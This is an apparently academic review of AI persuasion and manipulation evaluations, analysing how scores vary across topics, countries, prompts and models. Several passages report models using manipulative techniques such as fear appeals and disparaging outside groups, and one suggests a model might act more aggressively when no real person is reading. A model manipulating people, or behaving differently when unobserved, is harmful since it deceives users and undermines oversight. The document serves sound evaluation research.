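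Differences between countries in how readily people respond would still affect how many people a model influences. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a 20% response rate in one country to 33%, a gain of 13 percentage points, and a 50% rate in another to 67%, a gain of 17. But that difference is a much smaller problem for generalizing a score than an odds ratio of 3 in one country and 1 in another.

In public policy, the topics also changed with the country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers. Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes) and police use of facial recognition. The British considered tax on private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. No topic appeared in all three countries, and only facial recognition appeared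 in two. A difference between the Indian and British results on public policy could therefore come from the participants or the topics.

The comparisons between Britain and the US suggest that the choice of policy topics affects the results. In public policy, where two of the three topics were different, the countries differed on three of the four outcomes. In finance and health, where British and American participants saw the same funds and supplements, the countries differed on two of the eight outcomes, both involving money. Comparing the countries only on facial recognition, the policy topic they shared, would be a cleaner test, with roughly 400 British and 450 American participants.

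Topics cannot explain all the differences between countries, though. The appendix lists the same supplements for every country, and Indian participants differed from those in the other two countries on all four health outcomes. But participants chose whether to consider sleep, digestion or inflammation, so the mix of topics may still have differed between countries.

### The design in generalizability terms

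The study tests every combination of domain, country and steering, with different participants in each. It evaluates only one model, so it cannot produce a generalizability or dependability coefficient, however many people take part.

Each domain had its own task, cards and actions, so the domain component's standard deviation of 0.42 includes differences in these as well as in domain. It could shrink if every domain used the same kind of control, but it might also grow, because a strong control in one domain can hide a strong effect.

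Topics are arranged differently in each domain. In public policy they are mostly nested within countries. In health, three topics appeared in every country, but participants picked their own, so the people who considered sleep were not a random sample. Finance again has Brennan's "problem of one", because its only topic was the choice between a steady fund and a risky one, with Indian versions of both for Indian participants. The largest effects in the study come from this one decision about invented funds, so they don't show whether the model would do as well with mortgages, pensions or cryptocurrency.

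Other documents from the company offer a limited comparison between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier British study with 610 participants. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, but a study of this size could detect only fairly large differences. At most 421 people chatted with each model, and each belief measure applied to only some of them, so a real gap of ten percentage points could easily fail to reach significance.

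Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. A maximum is a poor basis for comparing models because it depends on which outcomes and domains the evaluators included. In the nine studies published a month later, the highest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro was 4.76. Two models with the same maximum can also differ on every other result.

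King writes that the company has released all the materials needed to run studies with the same method. Other teams could use them to run the finance and health tasks on several models, which would produce the first data from this design on whether models rank in the same order in both domains.

### Propensity varies for different reasons

The researchers reported both efficacy and propensity for the same conversations only in public policy, because that was the only domain on which they had checked their automated judge. Explicit steering raised the model's propensity to manipulate from 8.8% of responses to 30.3%, but raised the share of flipped beliefs only from 46% to 49%.

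Individual techniques also had no consistent link with success. Blaming or disparaging an outside group and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the participant were both associated with more belief change, but appeals to fear and guilt were not. No technique was significantly associated with whether people acted.

The difference between the two models in the company's earlier study also depended on the measure. On propensity, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when merely asked to help someone decide. The efficacy study found no matching increase. A variance component for models estimated from one measure would therefore be a poor estimate for the other.

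Propensity also depends on whether the participant is a real person or a simulated one. Akbulut and colleagues repeated the public policy conversations with an AI model playing the participant. The judge found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave, but they could also instruct the model to be more aggressive when no real person would be reading. For both reasons, rates from simulated conversations shouldn't be used as estimates of the rates with real people.

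Automated tests allow comparisons across many more settings. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding measured how often six models manipulated in six simulated environments, from negotiations to workflows in which the model acts on its own. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment barely predicted its rank in another.

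An average correlation of this kind is roughly the generalizability coefficient of a test with a single environment. On that reading, averaging over all six environments would raise the coefficient only to about 0.26, and reaching 0.8 would take about 70 environments. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six models. If the true correlation were 0.2, 16 environments would be enough to reach 0.8, though that is still more than most evaluations use. These figures apply only to propensity. The study doesn't show whether the models' ability to change people's minds is equally inconsistent across environments.

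An evaluator therefore needs separate G studies for propensity and efficacy. For propensity, the important facets are likely to be the prompt, the environment, the simulated or real participant, and the judge. For efficacy, the judge is irrelevant, but the control group and the particular participants matter a great deal. An evaluator who used one set of variance components for both would choose the wrong number of prompts for one score and the wrong number of participants for the other.

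### The case for testing in each context of use

Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the high-risk domains and the countries where people are likely to use it. This is sensible for a product with a narrow purpose, because its scores don't need to generalize across domains. A company that sells an investment assistant in India can test it on Indian investors and treat both domain and country as fixed.

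This advice is harder to follow for a general-purpose model such as Gemini, which people use in many domains. No developer can run a human experiment in every domain and country, yet Google DeepMind has to make a broad judgment about whether each model has reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Testing each domain separately also still requires several topics within each one, as the single financial decision shows.

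A different use of the same ten thousand people would help with both problems. The researchers could test four models on five topics in each of the three domains, with one control group per topic shared by all four models. That makes 60 combinations of model and topic, with about 110 people chatting in each and about 220 in each control group. The researchers would lose the comparisons of countries and prompts, and the result for any single combination would be imprecise. But they could estimate how much models differ overall, how much each model's effect varies with the topic, and, roughly, whether the models that do best in finance also do best in health.

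## Seven models compared on two political topics

Google DeepMind's nine studies tested one model, while Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven, all on the same two political topics. Their two experiments, run in August and November 2025, had 19,145 American participants in total. Because the design crosses models with topics, the results can serve as a small generalizability study (G study).

The two topics were raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and letting undocumented immigrants qualify for in-state tuition, the lower fees that public colleges charge state residents. In Study 1, with 12,988 people, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 always argued for in-state tuition and against the higher minimum wage. In Study 2, with 6,157 people, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 argued against whatever the participant already believed.

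Both studies also randomized the model's instructions between a plain prompt to persuade and an information prompt to lead with evidence, figures and research findings. The control groups watched an unrelated video or, in part of Study 1, looked at a blank page. The effects below are percentage-point differences from the control group in the share of people who backed the chatbot's side.

### Variance components from eight effects

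Study 1 produced eight effects, averaged over the two prompts.

| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 19.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | 17.50 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 15.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.35 |
| Topic average | 20.28 | 13.60 | 16.94 |

The variance components follow in four steps.

1. The variance of the four model averages is 3.05.
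2. The variance of the two topic averages is 22.28.
3. Adding a model's average to a topic's average and subtracting the overall average predicts each effect. For Claude on immigration this gives 19.15 + 20.28 − 16.94 = 22.49, and the actual effect was 22.4. No prediction misses by more than about 0.3 points, and the variance of these misses, with three degrees of freedom, is 0.13.
4. The averages contain some of this leftover variation, so it has to come out. The component for models is 3.05 − 0.13/2 = 2.98, and the component for topics is 22.28 − 0.13/4 = 22.25.

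| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation (points) | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2.98 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Topics | 22.25 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Interaction and sampling error | 0.13 | 0.4 | 3 |

The study detected no model-topic interaction. The leftover variance was 0.13, which is less than sampling error alone should produce. The published standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.4 points, and after removing the part that comes from the shared control groups, they imply a leftover variance of about 1.0. Chance would produce a figure as low as 0.13 only about one time in twenty, so a repeat of the study would probably find more leftover variance.

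Switching from the minimum wage to immigration raised every model's score by between 6.1 and 7.3 points, while the gap between the best and worst model was only about 4 points on either topic. A ranking can therefore be stable even when every score shifts. If sampling error is set at 1.0 instead of 0.13, which was low by chance, a test of this size on one topic would have a generalizability coefficient of about 0.7, making it a fair guide to which model is more persuasive. Its dependability coefficient would be about 0.1, making it a very poor guide to how persuasive any of them is.

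### How little two topics can pin down

The topic component is based on a single difference, the 6.7 points between the two topic averages, so it has one degree of freedom. The usual 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about 2 points to about 150, which is beyond the scale's maximum of 100. The data therefore rule out a negligible difference between topics on this measure, but they set no useful upper limit.

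The estimate also depends on how the researchers coded the answers. On the original five-point scale, the average effect was 0.57 for immigration and 0.52 for the minimum wage. That makes the standard deviation between topics about 0.03, smaller than the 0.05 between models. The coding probably matters because people started from different positions on the two topics. Their average rating was 4.15 out of 5 for the higher minimum wage and 2.83 for in-state tuition. Someone who drops from strong to mild support for the minimum wage has moved on the scale but still disagrees with the chatbot.

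An earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), included a third topic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued about the same two policies and about whether transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as. The effects were 20.3 points on immigration, 12.5 on the minimum wage and 6.0 on transgender rights. The standard deviation between topics, after subtracting sampling error, is about 7 points. On the five-point scale it is about 0.14, nearly three times the difference between models in Study 1. With the third topic included, topics vary more than models do on both measures.

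That comparison is loose, because the 2025 experiment used one older model and a different prompt, which limited replies to 60 words and included an instruction to build rapport. The figure also includes any model-topic interaction. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat the small difference on Study 1's five-point scale as typical.

A score can change even when the topic and the material stay the same. In the March 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a 43-second video in favour of in-state tuition, which raised support by 19.1 points. When Chen, Kalla and Le showed the same video in August to new participants from the same recruitment site, support rose by 13.5 points. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The August participants were already more favourable to the policy, which may have left fewer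 people to persuade.

Chen, Kalla and Le faced this problem on the minimum wage, where they ran no new advertisement and used the 2025 result as their benchmark. The advertisement had moved people by 9.7 points, but the estimate fell to 5.9 after they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones. A chatbot that scored 8 would be less persuasive than the advertisement by the first estimate and more persuasive by the second.

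### The side argued

Study 1 cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the side argued, because the models argued only for one policy and only against the other. The 4.7-point difference could arise because immigration is an easier topic than the minimum wage, or because arguing for a policy is easier than arguing against one. Study 2 covered both sides of both topics.

| Position argued | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 | Average |
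|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 | 24.6 |
| Against in-state tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 16.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 13.5 |

The simple average over the two sides is 15.6 points for immigration and 15.0 for the minimum wage, so the topics hardly differ. The side matters much more, particularly on immigration. Immigration looks 11 points easier with the combination used in Study 1, for tuition and against the minimum wage, but 10 points harder with the opposite combination. Study 1 could well have reached the opposite conclusion about which topic is easier if it had used the other two sides.

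It therefore makes more sense to treat each position, rather than each topic, as a condition. Repeating the calculation with four positions gives a standard deviation of 7.4 points between positions and 2.6 between models. Every model scored highest when arguing for in-state tuition and lowest when arguing against it, so the main pattern of Study 1 holds. The position argued and the people who hear it raise or lower all the scores together more than the topic itself does.

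All four models were more persuasive when they argued for a policy, which is the more liberal side on both topics. Chen, Kalla and Le pooled the two topics and found that Claude moved people by 26.2 points when arguing in favour and 11.8 when arguing against. For Grok the figures were 16.9 and 7.9.

This does not show that language models are better at making liberal arguments. Each participant heard the case against their own view, so the liberal arguments went to people who initially opposed the policy and the conservative arguments to people who supported it. These groups differ in much more than the argument they heard. Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, or that the conservatives who sign up for paid online surveys may be unusual. A large majority of the sample favored a higher minimum wage, so its opponents were few and perhaps weakly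 committed. The result could also be specific to these two policies.

Researchers could randomly assign which side of the policy each participant hears, so that some supporters and some opponents hear each argument. Comparing the two arguments among people with the same starting view would then separate the effect of the side from the effect of the audience. The average effect would probably be smaller, because many participants would hear arguments they already agreed with.

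### Does persuasive ability carry over between topics?

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude from the similar rankings that a model's persuasive ability generalizes across topics. In Study 2, the order was Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Grok on both immigration and the minimum wage. In Study 1, the only change between topics was that Grok and GPT-4.1 swapped places at the bottom, which is well within sampling error.

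Two topics give this claim some support. If the rankings on the two topics were unrelated, four models would rank in the same order on both one time in 24. Grok 4 also came last for all four positions in Study 2. If the rankings were random, the same model would come last all four times in one case out of 64.

But both studies used the same two topics. In Study 1, the correlation between the four models' scores on the two topics is 0.96, with an approximate 95% interval from 0 to 0.999. Both topics are also long-debated American policy disputes in which money is a large part of the argument. The results don't show whether Claude would lead on a moral question such as abortion, on a subject nobody has an opinion about yet, or on a choice between two investments.

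There are also hints of an interaction in Study 2. Claude beat GPT-5 by 8.9 points when arguing for in-state tuition but trailed it by 2.0 when arguing against. That swing is at least 2.4 standard errors, but it is the largest of several possible comparisons, and some large swings will occur by chance.

The 2025 experiment contains a clearer reversal, between a chatbot and a campaign video. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the videos on immigration and the minimum wage, but on transgender rights the video did 3.6 points better. Each topic had its own video, which ran for 60 seconds on transgender rights and 30 on the minimum wage, so the reversal may come from an unusually good video rather than from the topic.

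Studies with more topics offer only partial checks. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) crossed six models with 12 topics and found no significant difference between models on any topic after correcting for the number of tests. It did not tell the models to persuade anyone, so it measured incidental influence. With only about 43 people discussing each topic with each model, it could detect a difference between two models on a single proposal only if the gap was at least roughly half a point on the 0-to-10 scale, or 5 points out of 100. Most of the differences in Study 1 were smaller than that. The result is consistent with the models being similar, but it can't show whether they rank in the same order from topic to topic.

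In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive on all ten British policy issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Some of that range is sampling error, but the results resemble the pattern in Study 1, with the same winner on every issue and a margin that depends on the issue. However, the gap between AI and people is larger than the gap between leading models, so changing the issue should be less likely to reverse the ranking.

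### The prompt can reorder the models

The prompt disturbed the rankings far more than the topic did. These are the Study 2 results, pooled over both topics and both sides.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The correlation between the models' scores under the two prompts is −0.05, compared with 0.96 between the two topics in Study 1, though both figures come from only four models. The same variance calculation puts the standard deviation of the model-prompt interaction at about 4 points and that of lasting differences between models at zero.

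GPT-5's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It appears in all four positions. The estimates are most precise for arguments against the minimum wage, and there the model's effect fell from 18.1 to 9.9 points, a drop of nearly four standard errors. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information prompt in Study 1, falling from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while the other three models changed by less than two points. The evidence for Claude's gain is weaker, because the gain came entirely from the minimum wage topic. On immigration, Claude did slightly worse with the information prompt.

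Averaging over the models would have hidden the differences between them. On the minimum wage, the average effect was 13.7 points with the plain prompt and 14.0 with the information prompt. On immigration, it was 18.4 and 15.8. The result of a single-model study would have depended on the model, since the choice of prompt nearly halved the effect for GPT-5 but made little difference for Claude.

To look for a cause, Chen, Kalla and Le had another model, GPT-5.2, rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 more often urged people to do something, such as call a state representative, and people's views changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. With the information prompt, it made fewer of them and hedged more. Citing sources and numbers was barely associated with persuasion.

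This account is plausible, but participants' growing agreement could have prompted the appeals, rather than the other way around. In one of the published examples, the chatbot tells the participant to contact their representatives just after remarking that they agree. If a model makes appeals only to people it is already persuading, the same correlation will appear even if the appeals do nothing. Claude also made fewer appeals under the information prompt, yet it became more persuasive overall.

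The interaction matters for other studies because the information prompt became a common choice after British experiments found it the most persuasive of eight. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used it with an OpenAI model for that reason. If that model responds as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did, the experiment understates how persuasive the model can be. Hackenburg and colleagues used the information strategy for every AI model in their attitude studies and described Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. In Study 2, Claude was also the best of the four models with the information prompt, but not with the plain one. Some of Claude's lead in the British results may therefore depend on the information prompt.

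Giving every model the same prompt is a fair way to compare how they respond to that prompt. It is less suitable for testing misuse, where the relevant score is each model's best across several prompts. In Study 2, the best scores were 20.4 points for GPT-5 and 20.3 for Claude.

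## British experiments on up to 707 political topics

The 707 topics in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* are a far wider sample than the two American ones. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults, most of whom talked to one of 19 models about a political statement. For each conversation, a computer picked the statement and one of eight prompts at random, and usually the model too.

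Many people took part more than once, so the responses came from 42,357 individuals. All had signed up to Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they are not a representative sample of the country. Reweighting the main results to match the census on age, sex and education made almost no difference, but the reweighting can't correct for other differences between paid survey-takers and everyone else.

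### How the researchers drew up the topics

The first experiment used ten statements from polls by the British company YouGov. Hackenburg and colleagues chose statements that covered different policy areas, balanced liberal and conservative positions, and had moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in either direction.

All the later conversations used a list of 697 statements, which the researchers built from two sources.

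1. They collected 611 topics from YouGov's website. GPT-4o then removed topics that had no bearing on current British politics, topics too specific to Britain to make sense in a country like the US, and topics about named individuals. This left 384.
2. They wrote down 15 main areas of political debate, such as immigration and health care. GPT-4o proposed six sub-topics for each area and four statements for each sub-topic, two liberal and two conservative. This produced another 360.

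Finally, the researchers removed 47 statements that were unclear, irrelevant or awkwardly worded.

The list can reasonably represent general policy questions that a pollster might ask the British public. It can't represent opinions about politicians or disputes specific to Britain, because the filter removed them, and it includes no personal decisions about money or health. GPT-4o wrote about half of the statements and was one of the models tested, so the list may favour subjects on which language models can produce plenty of arguments. The statements are also weighted equally, so a question that few people care about counts as much as one that decides elections.

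### The missing spread across topics

This dataset could show better than any other in the field how much persuasion varies between topics, but the paper doesn't report that variation. None of the 170 tables in the supplement gives the effects by topic or their standard deviation. The code, aggregated data and full list of statements are online, so another team could probably calculate the variation.

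The long list had just under 100 conversations per topic. The published standard errors imply that people's second ratings vary by about 16 points around what their first ratings would predict, so the average for a single topic would have a standard error of at least 1.6 points, which is too imprecise to show which topics are easiest. But nearly 700 such averages would together give a very good estimate of the standard deviation between topics, which is what an evaluator needs.

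The published results allow an indirect comparison, because three models argued about both sets of topics. Among participants who also answered a survey a month later, GPT-4o had moved opinion by 8.8 points on the ten topics and 9.0 on the 697. The figures for two open models from Meta were 8.7 and 8.1 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 5.2 and 5.9 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each model's difference between the two sets is within sampling error, so the ten carefully chosen topics gave about the same average as the 697.

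The close match between GPT-4o's scores on the ten topics and the full list is only weak evidence that the topics were alike. Suppose the standard deviation between topics were 5 points, close to the 4.7 in the first American study of the minimum wage and in-state tuition. The average of ten random topics would typically miss the full list's average by about 1.6 points, but GPT-4o's two scores would still fall within 0.2 points of each other about one time in eleven. The ten topics were also not random. Balancing the two sides and avoiding extreme levels of support probably brought their average closer to the full list's than ten random topics would have.

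### Prompts, training, size and personalization

The experiments were designed mainly to compare ways of making a model more persuasive. In the table, "post-training" is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model replies, and "compute" is the amount of calculation used in the earlier stage.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
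| Instruction to supply facts instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Picking the most promising of 12 draft replies at each turn, open models | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Picking the most promising of 12 or 20 drafts, commercial models | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Personalization | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The instruction to supply facts raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The gain between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe they are the same size and differ only in post-training. A score for "GPT-4o" therefore applies to the version tested, and a developer can't assume it will hold after the next update.

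The figure for compute is of limited use for predicting how persuasive new models will be. It comes from a line fitted across models of very different sizes, the smallest of which moved people by only 1.2 points. Among commercial models alone, the gain from ten times the compute was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were probably much larger than the March version of GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive.

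The experiments tested personalization by giving the model the participant's first rating and their reasons for it. Later experiments also gave it facts such as age and party. No version added more than a point. An evaluator can probably leave out personalization without changing a score much, at least for models of that generation.

Nearly every comparison averages over hundreds of topics, so an unlucky choice of topics can't explain these gains, but the choice of models could. In the third experiment, which tested GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and two versions of GPT-4o, the standard deviation after removing sampling error was about 2.0 points between the eight prompts and 1.4 between the four models. In the second experiment, which used the same topics but mostly Meta's models, the standard deviation between prompts was about 1.0.

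Most of that change came from prompts that did badly. "Deep canvassing", which has the model draw out a person's views before arguing, was 0.7 points less persuasive than the basic prompt in the second experiment and 3.5 points less persuasive in the third. Those results differ by about four standard errors, so a variance component for prompts can go out of date when the models change. The instruction to supply facts beat the basic prompt in all of these experiments, but the same wording made GPT-5 less persuasive in Chen and colleagues' comparison of seven models.

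Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive someone could make an AI by combining the most effective model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

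### Newer models against expert humans

All 19 models date from May 2025 or earlier. The best British evidence on newer models is *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the June 2026 follow-up, in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models in the attitude experiments included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the first two experiments, the models shifted people's attitudes by an average of 13.9 points compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

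That is higher than the 11.8 points for the best unmodified model in 2025, but the newer models may explain little of the difference. Every model in the follow-up was instructed to supply facts, while the 2025 figure is an average over all eight prompts. The follow-up also used a different set of only ten topics, which competitive debaters had chosen as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. Later models have had large effects elsewhere. In the study by Velez and colleagues, an open conversation about a universal basic income with DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 had a 21-point effect.

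The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. AI's advantage was 8.2 points over the ordinary users, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over the debaters. The advantage was still 4.1 points over debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

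AI's estimated advantage ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten topics. This range overstates how much the true advantage varies, because chance probably raised the highest estimate and lowered the lowest. With about 650 AI conversations and 420 human ones per topic, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points. Ten such estimates would typically span 3 to 5 points even if the true advantage were the same on every topic. The actual span of 6.6 points suggests that the true advantage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 2 points across topics, though this calculation is rough because it uses only the two extremes.

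The range across subgroups of participants, from 3.3 to 9.0 points, is even harder to interpret. There were 49 overlapping subgroups, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates tends to widen by chance as the number of estimates grows. The tests of individual characteristics are a better guide. After correction for the number of tests, only 2 of the 14 characteristics made a reliable difference. These were how much people knew about the issue and their initial opinion, and initial opinion mattered much more. AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the position it argued and 3.7 among people fairly favourable to it, who also had less room to move towards it.

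An AI's advantage over human persuaders is also a different score from its effect relative to a control group. Suppose the AI moves people by 20 points on an easy topic and human persuaders move them by 14, while on a hard topic the figures are 8 and 2. The AI's advantage is 6 points on both topics, even though its own effect is less than half as large on the hard one. The advantage changes only when a change of topic shifts the two effects by different amounts (an interaction between topic and persuader).

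The range from 3.0 to 9.6 therefore can't show how much the AI's own effect varies between topics. It does help establish whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people, and the answer is consistent across the ten topics. But the size of the advantage depends on which people the researchers recruit, as the gap between 8.2 and 4.1 points shows.

### Does an attitude score predict anything else?

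Participants in these experiments gave their second rating immediately after the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the three attitude experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

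The time of measurement can also change a comparison. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model when attitudes were measured immediately afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that after a month the effect was 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message. An evaluator who cares about lasting influence would therefore have little reason to prefer either format.

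Two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 17,950 responses in total, provide a harder test of generalization, from attitudes to behaviour. AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was near zero across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. The pooled correlation is about 0.09, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.51.

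A strong link is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. Noise may partly explain why the measured link is weak. Each combination in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so each effect on signing had a standard error of about 2 points, which may be as large as the real differences between combinations. In the second experiment, the strategies differed reliably in their effect on signing, so its low correlation is more informative, although it is based on only eight data points.

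Other results from the petition experiments suggest that attitudes and signing respond to different things. Across the 15 combinations, attitudes moved more where participants said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but signing did not (−0.15). Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already had. This could also affect comparisons between topics, since a popular cause might score low on attitudes because few people are left to persuade, and high on behaviour because many supporters could sign.

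The eight strategies also differed less in their effect on behaviour than on attitudes. The most effective strategy raised petition signing by about one and a half times as much as the least effective, while the largest effect on attitudes towards the petition was more than ten times the smallest. Using a single prompt may therefore introduce less error when testing signing than when testing opinion.

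A result can depend on one topic even when the study measures behaviour. Participants in the first petition experiment could raise money for the organisation behind their petition by clicking on a screen, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI clicked more. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty, one of eight.

In their follow-up with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People first talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers increased it by 7p. The difference of about 15p is well established (interval 11p to 18p). The claim that the AI's effect was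 more than three times as large is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 12p.

The researchers traced AI's advantage in changing attitudes to the amount of information it supplied. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

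The donation study offers no such test, because its only AI condition told the model to explain what a donation would achieve. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping them make a concrete plan to act and leading them step by step towards a commitment, followed by giving information about the effect of a donation. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. They fit the petition results, in which facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures, but they don't establish what made people give.

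AI changed both attitudes and behaviour, and beat the professional canvassers at both, so an attitude score gives some reason to expect an effect on behaviour. Predicting which model or prompt will change behaviour most requires measuring behaviour for more than one cause. The donation study used one charity, one model and one prompt, so it did not test whether the same AI would raise as much for a less well-known cause.

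## What political science found about experiments on a single topic

Experiments on one charity or one policy are also common in political science. A researcher who wants to know whether people take their opinions from their party often tests this on one policy and then draws a conclusion about policies in general. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculated how often the confidence interval from such a study contains the "typical effect", their term for the average effect over all the topics the researcher could have used.

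### The error that a single-topic study leaves out

In the simplest design, a researcher puts half of N people in a treatment group and half in a control group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 2σ_y/√N, where σ_y is the standard deviation of people's answers. This allows for chance in who ended up in which group, but not for chance in which topic the researcher picked. If the true effects vary across topics with a standard deviation of σ_ψ, the standard error for the typical effect is larger:

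√(4σ_y²/N + σ_ψ²)

Clifford and Rainey took their values from an experiment on party cues, which are statements about where each party stands on a policy. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and σ_y was 1.87 and σ_ψ was 0.18. The table uses these values to show what happens when a study of one randomly chosen topic adds participants.

| People | Reported standard error | Standard error for the typical effect | Width of interval, as a share of what it should be | How often the 95% interval contains the typical effect |
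|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.374 | 0.415 | 90% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 55% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 0.068 | 0.193 | 35% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.184 | 20% | 31% |

With 1,000 people, the interval misses the typical effect 28% of the time instead of 5%. The study can also get the direction wrong. If the typical effect were zero, it would still find a significant positive effect 14% of the time, instead of the nominal 2.5%.

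Larger samples make this worse because the interval shrinks around the effect for the chosen topic, which is usually a bit above or below the typical effect. The estimate still improves with more people, as the third column shows, so this isn't a reason to run small studies. But the reported error falls much faster than the real one. Asking people for their opinion before the conversation, as most AI persuasion experiments do, has the same side effect because it makes only the estimate for the chosen topic more precise.

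These figures assume the researcher picked the topic at random, but researchers often pick one on which they expect a large effect. Clifford and Rainey mention a study of party cues that used food irradiation because few people knew or cared about it. If the chosen topic's effect is one standard deviation above average, the interval from a 1,000-person study contains the typical effect 67% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too high. With 3,000 people, the interval contains the typical effect only 25% of the time.

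Some AI experiments may have the same bias. Google DeepMind's finance and health studies used invented funds and supplements, so participants had no earlier opinion of them to defend. In the British comparison of AI with expert humans, debaters chose the ten topics on which they expected to be most persuasive.

Clifford and Rainey still see a use for single-topic studies. A topic with a large effect lets a researcher show with few resources that an effect exists, and starting there is reasonable if effects on other topics probably point the same way. An evaluator could likewise use one topic to test whether a model can change anyone's mind, but not to estimate how much it usually changes minds.

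### Spreading the same people over more topics

When a researcher divides N people equally among several randomly chosen topics, the error from the choice of topic averages out. With the party-cue values, the variance of the estimated typical effect is:

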